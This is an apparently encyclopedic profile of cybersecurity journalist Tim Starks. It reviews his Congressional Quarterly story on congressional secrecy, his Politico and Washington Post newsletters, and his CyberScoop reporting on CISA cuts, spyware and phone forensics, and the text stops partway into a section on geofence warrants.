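# Tim Starks: cybersecurity reporter at Congressional Quarterly, Politico, The Washington Post and CyberScoop

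## Starks's career, and reporting on a secretive Congress at Congressional Quarterly

Tim Starks is an American journalist who covers cybersecurity and government from Washington. He is a senior reporter at CyberScoop, a news site about computer security and related policy, and previously wrote the cybersecurity newsletters at Politico and The Washington Post. Before those jobs, he spent about twelve years at Congressional Quarterly (CQ), which publishes news about the US Congress. It was his longest job, and he mainly covered intelligence there.

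| Years | Employer | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2003 | Evansville Press, then Evansville Courier & Press, Indiana | City hall reporter; later statehouse bureau chief |
| Before 2003 | New York Sun | Set up the paper's Washington bureau |
| 2003 to March 2015 | CQ, later CQ Roll Call | Homeland security, then mainly intelligence, with spells on defense and foreign policy |
| 2015, some months | Freelance | The Economist, the New Republic, Foreign Policy, Vice, Bloomberg, the Guardian |
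| 2015 to 2020 | Politico | Morning Cybersecurity newsletter |
| Late 2020 to July 2022 | CyberScoop | Senior editor |
| July 2022 to end of 2023 | The Washington Post | Cybersecurity 202 newsletter |
| From March 2024 | CyberScoop | Senior reporter |

Starks is from Evansville, and his first full-time job was at the Press, then the city's afternoon daily. When The Washington Post hired him in 2022, Talking Biz News carried the announcement, which also mentioned The Queensberry Rules, the boxing blog he founded.

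CQ sells its reporting mostly to people who work on or around legislation. FiscalNote's *Award-Winning, Nonpartisan Congressional News & Analysis from CQ* dates CQ's coverage of Congress to 1945 and identifies its customers as government professionals, corporations and advocacy groups. In Starks's time there, CQ published the daily CQ Today, the magazine CQ Weekly, and narrower services on the budget, health and homeland security. The Williams College library guide *CQ Weekly Online* lists the magazine's contents as long reports on coming issues, the status of bills, "behind-the-scenes maneuvering" and every roll-call vote. Because CQ's readers already know how a bill becomes law, its reporters can write about procedure at greater length than a general newspaper would allow, and Starks's best-known CQ story depends on that extra length.

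Three other institutions come up throughout his later work. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began work in 2003, when the government merged about two dozen agencies in response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a part of DHS that dates from 2018, helps defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. The national cyber director, a White House post that Congress created in 2021, coordinates US cybersecurity policy. Sean Cairncross holds the post in 2026.

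Neither CISA nor the director existed when Starks arrived at CQ. CyberScoop's *Tim Starks* says he has covered cybersecurity "since 2003", a line repeated in his other biographies. He did begin writing about the subject then, but it was not yet his full-time beat. CQ hired him as a homeland security reporter, and he then mainly covered intelligence. Congressional Quarterly's *Masthead*, in a copy archived in January 2009, lists him with 34 others in the general news department, not among the four reporters on the separate staff of its homeland security service. About five years later, CQ Roll Call gave him a defense blog, Five By Five. Adweek's *CQ Roll Call Launches New Defense Blog* summed up his eleven years there as homeland security, intelligence and foreign policy, with no mention of cybersecurity. The blog was short-lived, and by the end of 2015 he was at Politico, where Adweek described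 his job as "the cybersecurity beat". His full-time work on the subject therefore began in 2015, after years of learning how Congress deals with secret agencies.

### Reporting on committees that meet in private

The House and the Senate each have an intelligence committee, which reviews the budgets and programs of the CIA, the National Security Agency and the other spy agencies. Most of the material the committees review is classified, and House members must take an oath of secrecy before they see it.

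The intelligence committees are weak sources even on their own subject. Mary Sturtevant, then on the Senate committee's staff, explained why in a 1992 article that the Federation of American Scientists later recovered (*A Candid Look at the Senate Intelligence Committee*, 2013). On most subjects, congressional staff hear from companies, campaigners, local officials and angry constituents, and can compare their accounts. But almost nobody outside the agencies is allowed to know anything about intelligence budgets, so the committee was, she wrote, "especially reliant on information provided by the very Community we hope to oversee". A reporter covering the committee then gets whatever part of that information the staff or members are willing and legally able to pass on.

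The full House and Senate rarely meet in secret. Congressional researchers counted 56 secret Senate sessions since 1929 and four secret House sessions since 1830, the last in 2008, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Committees close their doors much more often. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Lawmaking* (2011) lists six grounds on which a Senate committee may vote to exclude the public, including national security, trade secrets and the protection of a criminal investigation. Other work happens in private without a vote. Lawyers draft bills in confidence, chairs privately settle who will testify and which text the committee will amend, and House and Senate negotiators meet informally before the official meeting that the public may watch.

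Members often reveal the gist of a private meeting anyway, and Capitol Hill reporters are good at extracting it, according to the Congressional Research Service. But reporters get one participant's version, usually from someone with a reason to give it. A reporter can also write about the secrecy itself, as Starks did in late 2008. Much of the evidence for such a story is in rules, missing documents and things that did not happen on the public record.

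### "A Dome Under Lock and Key"

Starks's *A Dome Under Lock and Key* (2008) was the cover story of CQ Weekly for December 1, 2008, and went online the day before. Its thesis is that, despite televised debates and public hearings, "Congress is more secretive than its reputation suggests". Federation of American Scientists' *Secrecy and Security News* (2008) quoted this line in its list of the month's reporting. Because the claim compares Congress with its reputation, it could be true even if Congress was more open than the White House or the Supreme Court.

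Starks supported his case with examples of secretive practices. Free Government Information's *Problems of Access to Congressional Information*, written for librarians who handle government documents, highlighted several. One committee drafted a bill behind locked doors before another debated it in open session. A Senate committee kept its votes on a presidential nominee secret. At some committees' markups, the meetings where members amend a bill line by line, the amendments circulated on paper only on the dais where the members sat, so a visitor could listen to the whole meeting without knowing what the committee was voting on.

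Two further cases concern unreleased documents. The House Appropriations Committee, which writes the spending bills, had its own team investigating whether federal programs were worth the money, but it had published none of the team's reports for at least two years. The Senate had voted publicly almost two years earlier to disclose more of the letters in which senators ask for earmarks, which are money directed to particular projects. Someone quietly dropped the provision before the bill became law, and the letters stayed private.

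A second summary, *The Secret House of Congress* (2008), by the Sunlight Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigned for openness in Congress, is closer to Starks's beat. Leaders often released the final text of a bill hours before the vote. In the worst instance, members had to hunt for information about amendments to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the law that governs domestic spying, because the final version was not available when the House or Senate voted. The secrecy therefore left lawmakers as well as the public uninformed about a measure that few people outside the agencies could explain to them. Sunlight also listed the heavy classification of legislative work on defense and intelligence. Conference committees, where the two chambers reconcile their versions of a bill, were often closed even though they were supposed to be open.

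Most congressional offices relied on the reports of the Congressional Research Service, but the public could not easily get them. The Library of Congress, which houses the service, had given its reasons years before. According to Roll Call (2003), the Capitol Hill newspaper that later merged with CQ, the Library argued that publication might lose the service the constitutional protection that covers legislative work, expose its researchers to peer review and pressure, and come between members and their constituents. The first reason is a real legal worry. The second is odd, because most research offices consider peer review a benefit. The public could still obtain the reports, but doing so was inconvenient or expensive. Starks briefly mentioned government information that reached the public only through commercial sellers. CQ also sells government information, and FiscalNote now advertises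 every Congressional Research Service report since 1993 to its subscribers.

Almost everyone who wrote up the story at the time already agreed with it. Sunlight called it "terrific" and said it covered much the same ground as its own blog, and Free Government Information wanted it to be required reading. They probably repeated the cases most damaging to Congress. Still, a skeptic could check such cases, for example by finding out whether the Appropriations Committee published a report in those two years.

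### The charge of hypocrisy and the case for closed doors

Starks attributes the strongest language in the story to critics of congressional secrecy. *Index on Censorship, and Secrecy in Congress* (Aftergood, 2008) quotes the passage in which he reports that they find the secrecy undemocratic, "particularly hypocritical" and damaging to public confidence in government. Steven Aftergood, who ran the Federation of American Scientists' work on government secrecy, was also a long-standing critic of official secrecy.

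Congress passed the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can demand records from executive agencies, but exempted itself. The Federation of American Scientists' monthly list that noted Starks's story also includes news releases from two senators in the following two weeks. In one, Patrick Leahy accused the Bush administration of stonewalling subpoenas. In the other, Russ Feingold urged the president-elect to act against excessive government secrecy. Congress could not have met the standard the senators were applying, though they weren't wrong to complain, and there is no evidence here that either defended secrecy in Congress.

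In the passages that Starks's readers reproduced, the nearest thing to a defense of secrecy comes from Julian Zelizer, a historian of Congress at Princeton. Reformers in the 1970s opened up committee meetings and votes partly because they believed the public would think better of Congress for it. "That actually didn't happen," Zelizer told Starks. His point removes one argument for openness but doesn't supply one for secrecy. The Sunlight Foundation still objected that the 1970s reformers had only let people watch, whereas the internet would let them take part, which would repair Congress's image. This was more a hope than a finding, and the research that the Congressional Research Service cited three years later, which found that people liked Congress less the more they saw of it, couldn't settle the matter because it dated from 1995.

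A full defense of closed meetings appears in an unrelated 2011 report by the Congressional Research Service. It quotes Robert Luce, a congressman writing in 1922: "Behind closed doors compromise is possible; before spectators it is difficult." In private, a member can float an idea that would sound foolish on television, or concede a point without an opponent using it in the next campaign. The political scientist R. Douglas Arnold adds that opening committee meetings, a reform meant to weaken special interests, made them stronger, because lobbyists filled the seats and could watch whether each member kept his promises to them.

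The report's main example helps this side less than expected. In August 2011 Congress set up a joint committee of twelve members to find at least $1.2 trillion in savings over ten years. Sixteen groups, including Sunlight, asked it to work in public. Former senator Judd Gregg replied that people wanted a public forum "so that nothing happens". The committee's rules promised open meetings, but its two chairs agreed that members could consult in private beforehand, and much of the bargaining happened that way. In November the chairs announced that the committee had failed. One failure in a bitter year does not refute Luce, but it shows that privacy alone is not enough to produce a deal.

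Luce's argument justifies only some of the secrecy Starks found. It is a good argument for letting members draft and negotiate in private, so it partly excuses the bill written behind locked doors. It doesn't justify withholding an investigator's finished report on a federal program, when there is no deal left to negotiate, or the text of an amendment that members are about to vote on in front of an audience. It also doesn't explain why members themselves should lack the final wording of a surveillance law. The House more or less conceded part of this in January 2011, when new rules required committee chairs to post a bill's text online 24 hours before a markup and the results of recorded votes within 48 hours. Congress opened the research service's reports to the public in 2018. There is no sign that the CQ story led to either change.

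In 2009 the story won Starks the Sandy Hume Memorial Award for Excellence in Political Journalism, which the National Press Club in Washington gives to an outstanding reporter under 35. Another CQ reporter, Jonathan Allen, had won it the year before, according to Adweek's *CQ Reporter Honored With NPC's Political Journalism Award*. Most of Starks's later biographies list the prize, though he won it for a story about legislative procedure rather than cybersecurity. According to the National Press Club's *Club Honors Journalism Excellence in Annual Contest* (2009), the award was for "exposing the hypocrisy of a secretive Congress". Starks had argued in his own voice that Congress was more secretive than people thought, but had left the word "hypocritical" to the critics.

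## Writing a daily cybersecurity newsletter at Politico and The Washington Post

Politico hired Starks in 2015 to write Morning Cybersecurity, a weekday newsletter. He had only a few paragraphs for each item, compared with several pages for one idea in a CQ Weekly cover story, and the items were usually about something that had happened the day before. His readers were mostly people whose jobs involved cybersecurity policy, such as officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and security professionals. An edition opened with one lead item and several shorter ones, then listed job changes and one-line links to stories in other outlets. The Cybersecurity 202, which he later wrote for The Washington Post, also had a calendar.

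### Who read it, and who paid

Politico sent each edition to subscribers of Politico Pro, its paid policy service, at 6 a.m. and to everyone else at 10 a.m. The four-hour lead helps a lobbyist who has to brief a client at 9 a.m., but hardly matters to someone with a general interest in hacking.

The price also suggests that people bought Pro for work. Digiday's *Politico now has 20,000 paid subscribers* reported that Pro cost $8,000 for five people and brought in half of Politico's revenue. The sales team had spent years selling it to government contractors, federal agencies and other Washington firms. Pro's general manager, Bobby Moran, said business and editorial staff met every week to discuss what interested clients, although a "firewall" stopped the business side from telling journalists what to cover.

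The federal government was spending more than $16 million on Politico subscriptions by early 2025, according to a Politico executive cited in *News outlet Politico got dragged into the USAID chaos* (Dyos, 2025). Politico said most Pro subscribers worked in the private sector, but many of the officials Starks quoted probably read him too. That makes interviews easier to get and harsh coverage a little more awkward.

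The newsletter's advertisers came from the industry it covered. The edition that Starks (2018) sent out on December 5 carried two messages from ManTech, a contractor that sells cybersecurity services to defense, intelligence and civilian agencies. An item directly after the first message covered a proposed Pentagon rule that would discourage officials from putting price first when they buy IT services. The personnel notes further down included ManTech's new senior vice president. There are innocent reasons for both items, since the rule had appeared in the Federal Register the day before and the newsletter regularly listed new appointments. But readers had to get used to seeing the same company in both the advertising and the news.

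### The edition of February 15, 2019

The National Security Archive at George Washington University keeps a full copy of one Friday edition, Starks's *DHS highlights progress on DNS tampering prevention efforts* (2019). It has his byline, "with help from" his colleagues Eric Geller and Martin Matishak.

| Item | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Lead: agencies' progress on an emergency DNS order | Starks's own interview with Chris Krebs, then director of CISA |
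| CISA's budget | Figures from Senate appropriators, a colleague's story, and a conference call that Krebs held for reporters |
| Cyber Command's plan to disclose more of its election work | A Senate Armed Services Committee hearing |
| A Republican's objections to the House Democrats' election bill | Rep. Rodney Davis's remarks to reporters after a public event, and a House hearing |
| Security standards for gas pipelines | A Senate Energy Committee hearing |
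| A US-Polish working group on cyber threats | A joint statement by the two governments |
| A new chief information officer at the patent office | An agency announcement, credited to Patent Politics |
| Eight one-line links | Five news or analysis sites, and three organizations' own publications |

Only the lead story used an exclusive interview. All six main items were based on events or statements from the previous day, and they quoted only federal officials and members of Congress. None of those quoted came from an agency that had missed the deadline in the lead story.

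That story was about the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a website's name into the numerical address of the computer that hosts it. Anyone who can alter an organization's DNS records can redirect its visitors and email. The order, CISA's *ED 19-01*, explains how attackers had done this to several government domains. They obtained the login details for an account that could edit the records, and replaced the genuine address with one they controlled. Control of the records also let them obtain a valid encryption certificate, so they could read the redirected traffic without triggering a browser warning. On January 22, CISA gave civilian agencies ten business days to check their records, change passwords and add multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. The agencies also had to watch for certificates they had not requested.

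Krebs, the official in charge, told Starks that agencies were about 75 percent of the way through these tasks and that he was "pretty satisfied", though some very small agencies were struggling. Multi-factor authentication was the hardest task, because many agencies had handed their DNS records to outside companies that couldn't provide it. This information was useful to readers who ran government networks or sold services to the people who did.

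The 75 percent figure is hard to interpret. The summary at the top of the newsletter said most agencies had completed the tasks, while the item itself said agencies were 75 percent of the way there. If every agency had done three of the four tasks, the figure would be 75 percent and no agency would have finished. Starks did not explain how Krebs calculated it. Krebs was assessing his own agency's program, largely from progress reports by the agencies it covered. Under the order, an agency that could not add multi-factor authentication in time could instead report the reason and a later date, and agencies could not start the certificate task until CISA sent them the data. CISA was also required to send the homeland security secretary and the White House budget office a report on each agency's status by February 8, a week before the newsletter came out. The item does not mention that report,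 which would probably have clarified what the 75 percent meant.

The item also did not describe the extent of the damage. People familiar with the matter had told FedScoop that the tampering had affected at least six civilian agency domains (*DHS issues emergency order to prevent agency DNS hijacking*). The order did not require agencies to look for past tampering, so even full compliance would not have revealed whose email the attackers had read. These details would have been hard to fit into an item of fewer than 300 words.

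In the same interview, Krebs criticized a story about election security, and Starks gave the criticism one sentence. The story was The Daily Beast's *Trump's DHS Guts Task Forces Protecting Elections From Foreign Meddling*, published two days earlier. It cited three current and former DHS officials who described deep cuts to two CISA task forces, one of which had lost half its staff. A department spokesperson confirmed that some people had moved to other jobs, but said the department was hiring permanent election staff. Krebs then held a conference call to rebut the story. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA says it's ramping up election security efforts for 2020* (2019) noted that he called the task forces temporary and did not deny the reductions. Starks left out the outlet's name, the officials' evidence and the department's partial confirmation. He also quoted Krebs from a conference call, apparently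 the same one, on how CISA would use a larger election security budget. Anyone who read only that morning's newsletter got mainly Krebs's account, though Starks promised more from the interview soon and may have been saving the subject for a longer piece.

Leading with DNS was still reasonable. Other reporters were already covering the task forces, while the DNS figure came from Starks's own interview, and many of his readers had a direct interest in the deadline.

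The budget item was more careful in explaining why CISA's $1.68 billion was less than the year before. It attributed the drop to moving a biometric identification office to another part of DHS. Readers might otherwise have taken it for a cut to cybersecurity. Nextgov/FCW gave the agency's budget as $1.34 billion. The two totals may cover different parts of CISA, but neither outlet said what its figure included.

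The best of the shorter items was about the election bill. Davis said the bill would make elections easier to attack by putting them under federal control. The newsletter reported that he had not said which federal standards he would accept and that he declined to say whether he would press for a separate security bill. It also included the Democrats' reply that local officials cannot fend off foreign governments without federal help. The item went beyond repeating Davis's remarks, but it gave no evidence on whether federal standards make elections safer.

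At the bottom of the edition, a six-word item on the sale of NSO Group, the company behind the Pegasus phone spyware, links to the Israeli newspaper Globes, so the source for the sale is Globes rather than Starks. The copy also has small errors, such as "national gas pipelines" and a "Patent and Trade Office", which suggest the team was working fast.

Starks did not always do the original reporting in Morning Cybersecurity himself. Geller did the interviews for the lead of the December 2018 edition. Matishak reported the main item in Politico's *Cyber Command picks a deputy*, from late May 2019. The item was labeled "First in MC", meaning that the newsletter had the news before anyone else. Lee (2019) wrote a whole edition that month, *Trump's cyber workforce order gets bipartisan praise*.

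The May edition with Matishak's scoop also had a short interview with Kiersten Todt, who ran an institute that helps small businesses with security. Todt said the institute had reached the one million businesses it had aimed for in 2019, and that two thousand had fully signed up. The published interview, which the newsletter had edited for clarity, included no follow-up question about that 0.2 percent sign-up rate. The institute later reposted the whole edition on its website.

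### The Cybersecurity 202

Starks joined The Washington Post on July 18, 2022, to write the Cybersecurity 202, one of the Post's "202" newsletters, which also covered health, finance, energy and technology. In the memo that Roush published in *Washington Post hires Starks for cybersecurity newsletter*, the Post's editors described the readers as a "Washington leadership audience" and said that Starks would work closely with a researcher, Aaron Schaffer. Starks succeeded Joseph Marks, who had joined the Post in December 2018 and, according to Talking Biz News, had also once been a regular author of Morning Cybersecurity.

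The Post's newsletter differed from Politico's mainly in having a long opening article. Marks described his routine on the security company Forcepoint's podcast, in *Cyber Reporting in the Age of Dis /Misinformation and Escalating Nation-State Attacks*. He wrote about 600 words on one subject, and Schaffer wrote much of the rest. Marks had time to talk to three to five people before he finished at five or six in the evening. "It's always going to be a rough draft," he said, but he hoped to give readers some of the analysis that usually comes a day after the news. Starks took over the newsletter and worked with the same researcher, though his routine may have been different.

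On his first day, he helped with The Washington Post's *Inglis talks cybersecurity jobs, recruitment strategy ahead of White House summit* (2022). It opened with a long interview with Chris Inglis, then national cyber director, about a White House meeting that day. Three "keys" then summarized stories by other Post reporters, followed by short sections on Congress and foreign affairs and a "Daybook" of upcoming hearings and conferences. Politico's February 2019 edition had no calendar and referred readers to many more outside publications.

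The newsletter did not always check claims more carefully in longer articles. Inglis said that the country was short of 771,000 cybersecurity workers, up from 550,000 a year earlier, and that employers were still filling about two-thirds of the jobs. If the filled share had stayed the same, the total number of jobs must have grown by 40 percent in a year, a remarkable increase. The newsletter printed the numbers without saying where Inglis got them. It also cited Mark Montgomery of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, but he was talking about shortages inside the government.

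Companies that study online threats could supply exclusives too. In December 2023 the 202 reported research by Graphika, which tracks influence operations, on a disinformation campaign ahead of Taiwan's election. Graphika had not named a culprit. On a CyberWire podcast, *The United Kingdom's catastrophic ransomware attack* (2023), Starks distinguished Graphika's finding from his own inference that the people behind the campaign were probably Chinese, "whether it's the Chinese government or not". He pointed out that the posts used Chinese memes and clumsy Taiwanese and favored the party with the friendlier view of China. He considered forecasting part of his job, but said, "I have no confidence in my ability to predict where hackers are going."

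By then Starks was about to leave. In October 2023 the Post had offered voluntary buyouts to cut 240 jobs, almost a tenth of its staff. Axios' *WaPo offers voluntary buyouts in an effort to cut 240 jobs* (2023) reported that managers had been too optimistic about traffic, subscriptions and advertising. The paper had also lost hundreds of thousands of digital subscribers since its peak of three million. By late November only about half the people it needed had accepted, and the interim chief executive warned of layoffs, but Poynter (2023) reported in December that the paper had met its goal without layoffs. Roush (2023) reported on December 29, in *Starks among those departing Washington Post*, that Starks had taken the buyout.

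The Post's newsletter was defunct by March 2024. Politico kept its daily briefing, but by the end of that year only Pro subscribers received it. Everyone else got *Weekly Cybersecurity* on Mondays (Sakellariadis, 2024). A daily newsletter on such a narrow subject probably does better when employers pay for it than when it depends on a general newspaper's readers and advertisers.

### The Russian entry ban

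On March 14, 2024, Russia barred 227 Americans from entering the country, including Starks, who was number 169 on the list. Russia's *Foreign Ministry statement on personal sanctions against US citizens* (2024) called the ban partly a response to American sanctions on Russians who supported the Kremlin and the war in Ukraine. It accused the officials, business people, journalists and academics on the list of regularly making hostile statements or spreading "far-fetched allegations and outright slander" about Russian policy. It did not cite any articles, so it is unclear which of Starks's stories, if any, the ministry objected to.

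The list described him as "Observer, The Washington Post", probably a literal translation of the Russian word for a columnist, though he had left the paper months before. JURIST's *Russia bars entry to 227 US citizens* reported several outdated job titles on the list, along with misspelled names. Marks was also on the list, as were Post reporters Joseph Menn and Ellen Nakashima.

Starks heard about the ban from his former editor. He told The Record, in *Russia targets hundreds of Americans with new sanctions, including cyber journalists*, that he was "amused and bemused" and supposed that the Russians missed reading the Cybersecurity 202. He did not expect the ban to affect him. The article calls him and Marks "co-authors" of the newsletter, but the Post's hiring memo and the notice of Marks's departure show that they wrote it one after the other.

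## Reporting on cyber agencies, spyware and surveillance at CyberScoop

Five days after Russia announced its entry ban, Talking Biz News reported that Starks was returning to CyberScoop. CyberScoop is a trade publication owned by Scoop News Group, which also publishes FedScoop, DefenseScoop, StateScoop, EdScoop and AIScoop. The sites share stories, so some of Starks's work on CISA also appears on FedScoop.

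The group sells advertising and runs events. In April 2019 CyberScoop and FedScoop produced a cybersecurity forum, "presented by" the security company Forcepoint, where Karen Evans spoke. When Evans took a senior job at CISA in 2025, Starks wrote the story, and CyberScoop illustrated it with a photograph from the forum. A trade publication's sources, readers, speakers and sponsors often come from the same small set of people and companies, and there was nothing improper in this case.

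Starks first worked at CyberScoop as senior editor, working on colleagues' stories as well as writing his own, so it is hard to know how much credit he deserves for the awards of that period. While he was at the Post, the government technology site MeriTalk ran a biography that said his "writing and editing" had won, or contributed to work that won, four journalism awards in 2022. Roush (2024), in *Starks rejoins CyberScoop News as senior reporter*, counted three, all from the American Society of Business Publication Editors, for stories that Starks "wrote or contributed to". Roush dates them to "this year", meaning 2024, but the line probably comes from a 2022 biography. The fourth award may have come later or from another organization. Neither account names the winning stories.

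Starks is a senior reporter at CyberScoop. His headlines there from autumn 2025 to spring 2026 give a fair idea of what he covers.

| Subject | Examples |
|---|---|
| Cyber agencies' staff and leadership | Lawmakers questioning CISA's acting director about staffing; students on government cyber scholarships who fear debt |
| Cyber law in Congress | A bill to renew spying powers; proposals to treat ransomware attacks on hospitals as terrorism or homicide |
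| Commercial spyware | Landfall, on Samsung phones; Dante, from the successor to the spyware maker Hacking Team |
| Government surveillance | Geofence warrants; Jordan's use of phone-cracking tools |
| Foreign hackers | Chinese networks of hijacked routers; sanctions on North Koreans who launder stolen money |

He also writes some stories about AI. None of these headlines is about an offensive cyber operation by the US government.

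Many of Starks's stories start with an official announcement. For example, *Coast Guard, FBI board foreign ships coming to US to probe cyberattacks* (September 2026) reported that the Coast Guard and FBI had searched two tankers in the Gulf of Mexico. The evidence that hackers had broken into the ships' networks was the agencies' joint statement. Starks also regularly covers personnel changes. *Kirsten Davies to become national cyber director nominee* (November 23, 2026) covered Sean Cairncross's departure as national cyber director and the choice of Jay Clayton to fill the post temporarily.

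### "CISA is in trouble"

For a much larger piece published on February 25, 2026, *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same*, Starks asked people who had worked for or with CISA how the first year of the second Trump administration had affected it. Trump had resented the agency since 2020, when it contradicted his false claims of widespread election fraud. Starks found that CISA had lost roughly a third of its staff, closed entire divisions and become weaker even at its core work of protecting federal networks and coordinating with industry.

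Eight people besides the acting director spoke under their own names, including Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, Bennie Thompson, its top Democrat, and several former officials. Many others spoke anonymously, to be candid or to avoid retribution. Starks did not say how many, and readers cannot work it out from labels like "one industry source" and "another industry source." An earlier CyberScoop investigation, about four years after CISA's founding, gave a count of 14 current and former employees and 18 other people. It also found low morale and internal divisions, so some of CISA's trouble is older than the cuts.

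The anonymous quotations vary a lot in value. One industry source used to meet regularly with top CISA officials and now can't get a reply, which is first-hand evidence of a specific change. "Amateur hour" is much weaker evidence. The body of the story is more careful than its opening, which presents that phrase and three other short quotations as verdicts on the whole agency. "Amateur hour" was a former employee's reaction to news reports about the acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala. "Decimated" described only the staff working on election security and on persuading companies to build safer software. A third, "pretty much fallen apart", was something the former Biden official Rob Knake had said recently, apparently not to Starks.

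Starks gave no source or headcount for the central figure, "roughly a third". It is at least plausible given the plans reporters had heard about the previous spring. Temple-Raston and Smalley (2025), in *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA*, cited a source who said the agency wanted to remove about 1,300 people by cutting half its full-time staff and 40 percent of its contractors. The actual loss may have been smaller than planned, but the plan included contractors, and Starks did not say whether his figure did. Some of the people CISA lost had moved to other parts of DHS, so the government as a whole lost fewer.

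The figure then spread without new evidence. ASIS International's *CISA's Effectiveness Erodes* repeated it without the "roughly", along with several of the story's findings. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in May through its own reporting, though it too relied on former officials and industry leaders.

Some of the critics had something to gain. Caitlin Durkovich and Jeff Greene, both former officials, had recently started a firm that sells services CISA has scaled back, such as security assessments. Starks disclosed this, and it is a reason to discount their remarks a little. Errol Weiss is chief security officer of Health-ISAC, a group that health organizations use to share information about threats. He said companies could no longer assume that the government would step in, which is also a reason to join such a group,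 and Health-ISAC reposted the story on its website. Thompson is a political opponent of the administration. Garbarino's criticism is the most persuasive because he belongs to the president's party and still said that many of "the best and brightest" had left.

Some of Starks's sources also had good things to say. Kate DiEmidio, a former director of legislative affairs at CISA, thought that election security had been overstaffed compared with sectors that needed more help, and she praised the teams that had worked nights and weekends on incidents the previous summer. Greene said CISA was still publishing good reports, but he could not know how the volume compared with before. The story does not include a count of CISA's public alerts, which would have answered part of that question.

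Gottumukkala replied in a written statement that CISA remained "steadfast" and blamed the complaints on "a small minority who are upset that accountability and reform have come". In the passages Starks quoted, he did not dispute the loss of a third of the staff, and he listed "workforce right-sizing" among his aims. Garbarino and another senior Republican had asked for CISA's reorganization plans without success. Gottumukkala had said there weren't any, and Garbarino said he didn't think that was a lie.

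Later events supported much of the story. Nick Andersen replaced Gottumukkala as acting director. Many of Starks's sources had hoped that confirming the nominee, Sean Plankey, would rescue the agency, but Plankey withdrew that spring, as Starks reported for CyberScoop. By the time Trump nominated Michael LoSapio in November, CISA had gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director, according to DiMolfetta's *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA* (2026). It is still unknown whether a confirmed leader would revive the agency. LoSapio gave only general answers at his Senate hearing, as Starks's former Politico colleague Geller reported in *Trump's CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities* (2026).

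CISA's own hiring is better evidence, because the agency did not want to prove its critics right. In September, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Andersen was prioritizing operational teams and regional staff. A former official had told Starks that the regional offices were struggling after losing key people.

There was still no independent account of the damage. In August, five House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to study the cuts. They complained that Congress did not know enough about the cuts, according to *House Democrats ask GAO to study CISA workforce cuts* (Geller, 2026). These later events also don't show whether Starks's story was right about its most serious fear, that CISA could not cope if China activated malware already hidden in American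 networks.

### Landfall, and Cellebrite in Jordan

Spyware stories usually start with someone else's technical research. The reporter rarely has the infected phone, and most readers could not check the analysis even if they had it. Two of Starks's stories, published less than three months apart, relied on research backed by very different amounts of evidence.

The first, CyberScoop's *New Landfall spyware apparently targeting Samsung phones in Middle East*, came out on November 7, 2025. It was based on a report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The researchers had found commercial-grade spyware hidden in image files that attackers seemed to have sent through WhatsApp. The files exploited a flaw that Samsung did not yet know about, apparently without the victim having to tap on anything. The spyware could switch on the microphone or copy photos and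 contacts. The campaign dated from at least mid-2024 and had possible targets in Iran, Iraq, Morocco and Turkey.

Starks added an emailed comment from one of the researchers, Itay Cohen, who thought his team was seeing only part of the activity. Samsung did not immediately respond, and Starks quoted no outside experts or victims. Palo Alto Networks sells security products and so benefits from discovering new threats, but its researchers were cautious about the finding most likely to make headlines. Landfall's servers and web addresses resembled those of Stealth Falcon, a hacking group with suspected links to the United Arab Emirates, but the company said this did not prove a connection. Starks kept that caution in his article and used the word "apparently" in the headline.

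At least five other outlets wrote about Landfall the same day, according to a list of coverage on Megabeets. They were all reporting the same discovery, so they did not confirm it. Samsung's fix for the flaw is better support, as is CISA's order, issued a few days after the stories, that federal agencies install the update. Both concern only the flaw and don't help establish who was behind the spyware or whose phones it reached.

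The evidence was much stronger in January 2026, when Starks wrote *Researchers find Jordan government used Cellebrite phone-cracking tech against activists*. Cellebrite, an Israeli company, sells tools that copy the contents of a phone. They are not strictly spyware, because the police must physically have the phone. Starks covered research into whether the Jordanian authorities had used them on people who had protested in support of Palestinians or criticized the government.

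The research came from Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital surveillance. It examined four phones that the authorities had seized and later returned, and explained its methods in *From Protest to Peril*. An iPhone records an identifier for a computer that connects to it by cable. One activist's iPhone recorded such a connection a week after Jordan's intelligence service took it, and the identifier matched one in software files with Cellebrite's digital signature. A crash record on another iPhone contained the label "com.cellebrite.bruteforce". On an Android phone, an app with a name from Cellebrite's software appeared the day after the seizure, and someone deleted it soon after. Citizen Lab published these identifiers, so other specialists can look for them on other phones.

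Citizen Lab also had records from three criminal cases. These are valuable because their technical reports came from the Jordanian police, who had no reason to help Citizen Lab. The police copied the phone's contents in one case, tried to use Cellebrite but could not get past the passcode in another, and could not proceed in the third because the phones required a face scan. Citizen Lab's introduction nevertheless describes all seven cases as evidence that Cellebrite's products had extracted data. Starks more accurately applied the phrase "high confidence" only to the four phones and called the court documents additional evidence.

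Starks also got a fuller response from Cellebrite than Citizen Lab had. The company's public relations firm had told Citizen Lab, "As a matter of policy, we do not comment on specifics." Cellebrite spokesperson Victor Cooper told Starks that the company vets customers on human rights grounds, makes them certify that they have legal authority, and stops them from using its products when appropriate. Cooper would not discuss particular customers, and he did not deny the findings in any of the remarks Starks quoted. Jordan's embassy and one of its ministries did not respond.

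The story should have followed up on Cooper's last assurance. According to Citizen Lab, Russian authorities boasted that they were still using Cellebrite's tools a year after the company stopped selling there, because the main features work without an internet connection. Cellebrite can therefore cut off a customer and still be unable to stop it from using the tools.

The claim that Jordan broke human rights treaties is Citizen Lab's legal judgment, and Starks attributed it to the group. Jordan prosecuted several of these people under a 2023 cybercrime law and might argue that the searches were lawful, but it had not made that argument to Starks.

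### The geofence case

A geofence warrant requires a company to hand over data about the phones that were in a particular area at a particular time. Police use one when they know where and when a crime happened but have no suspect. Google received its first in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026).

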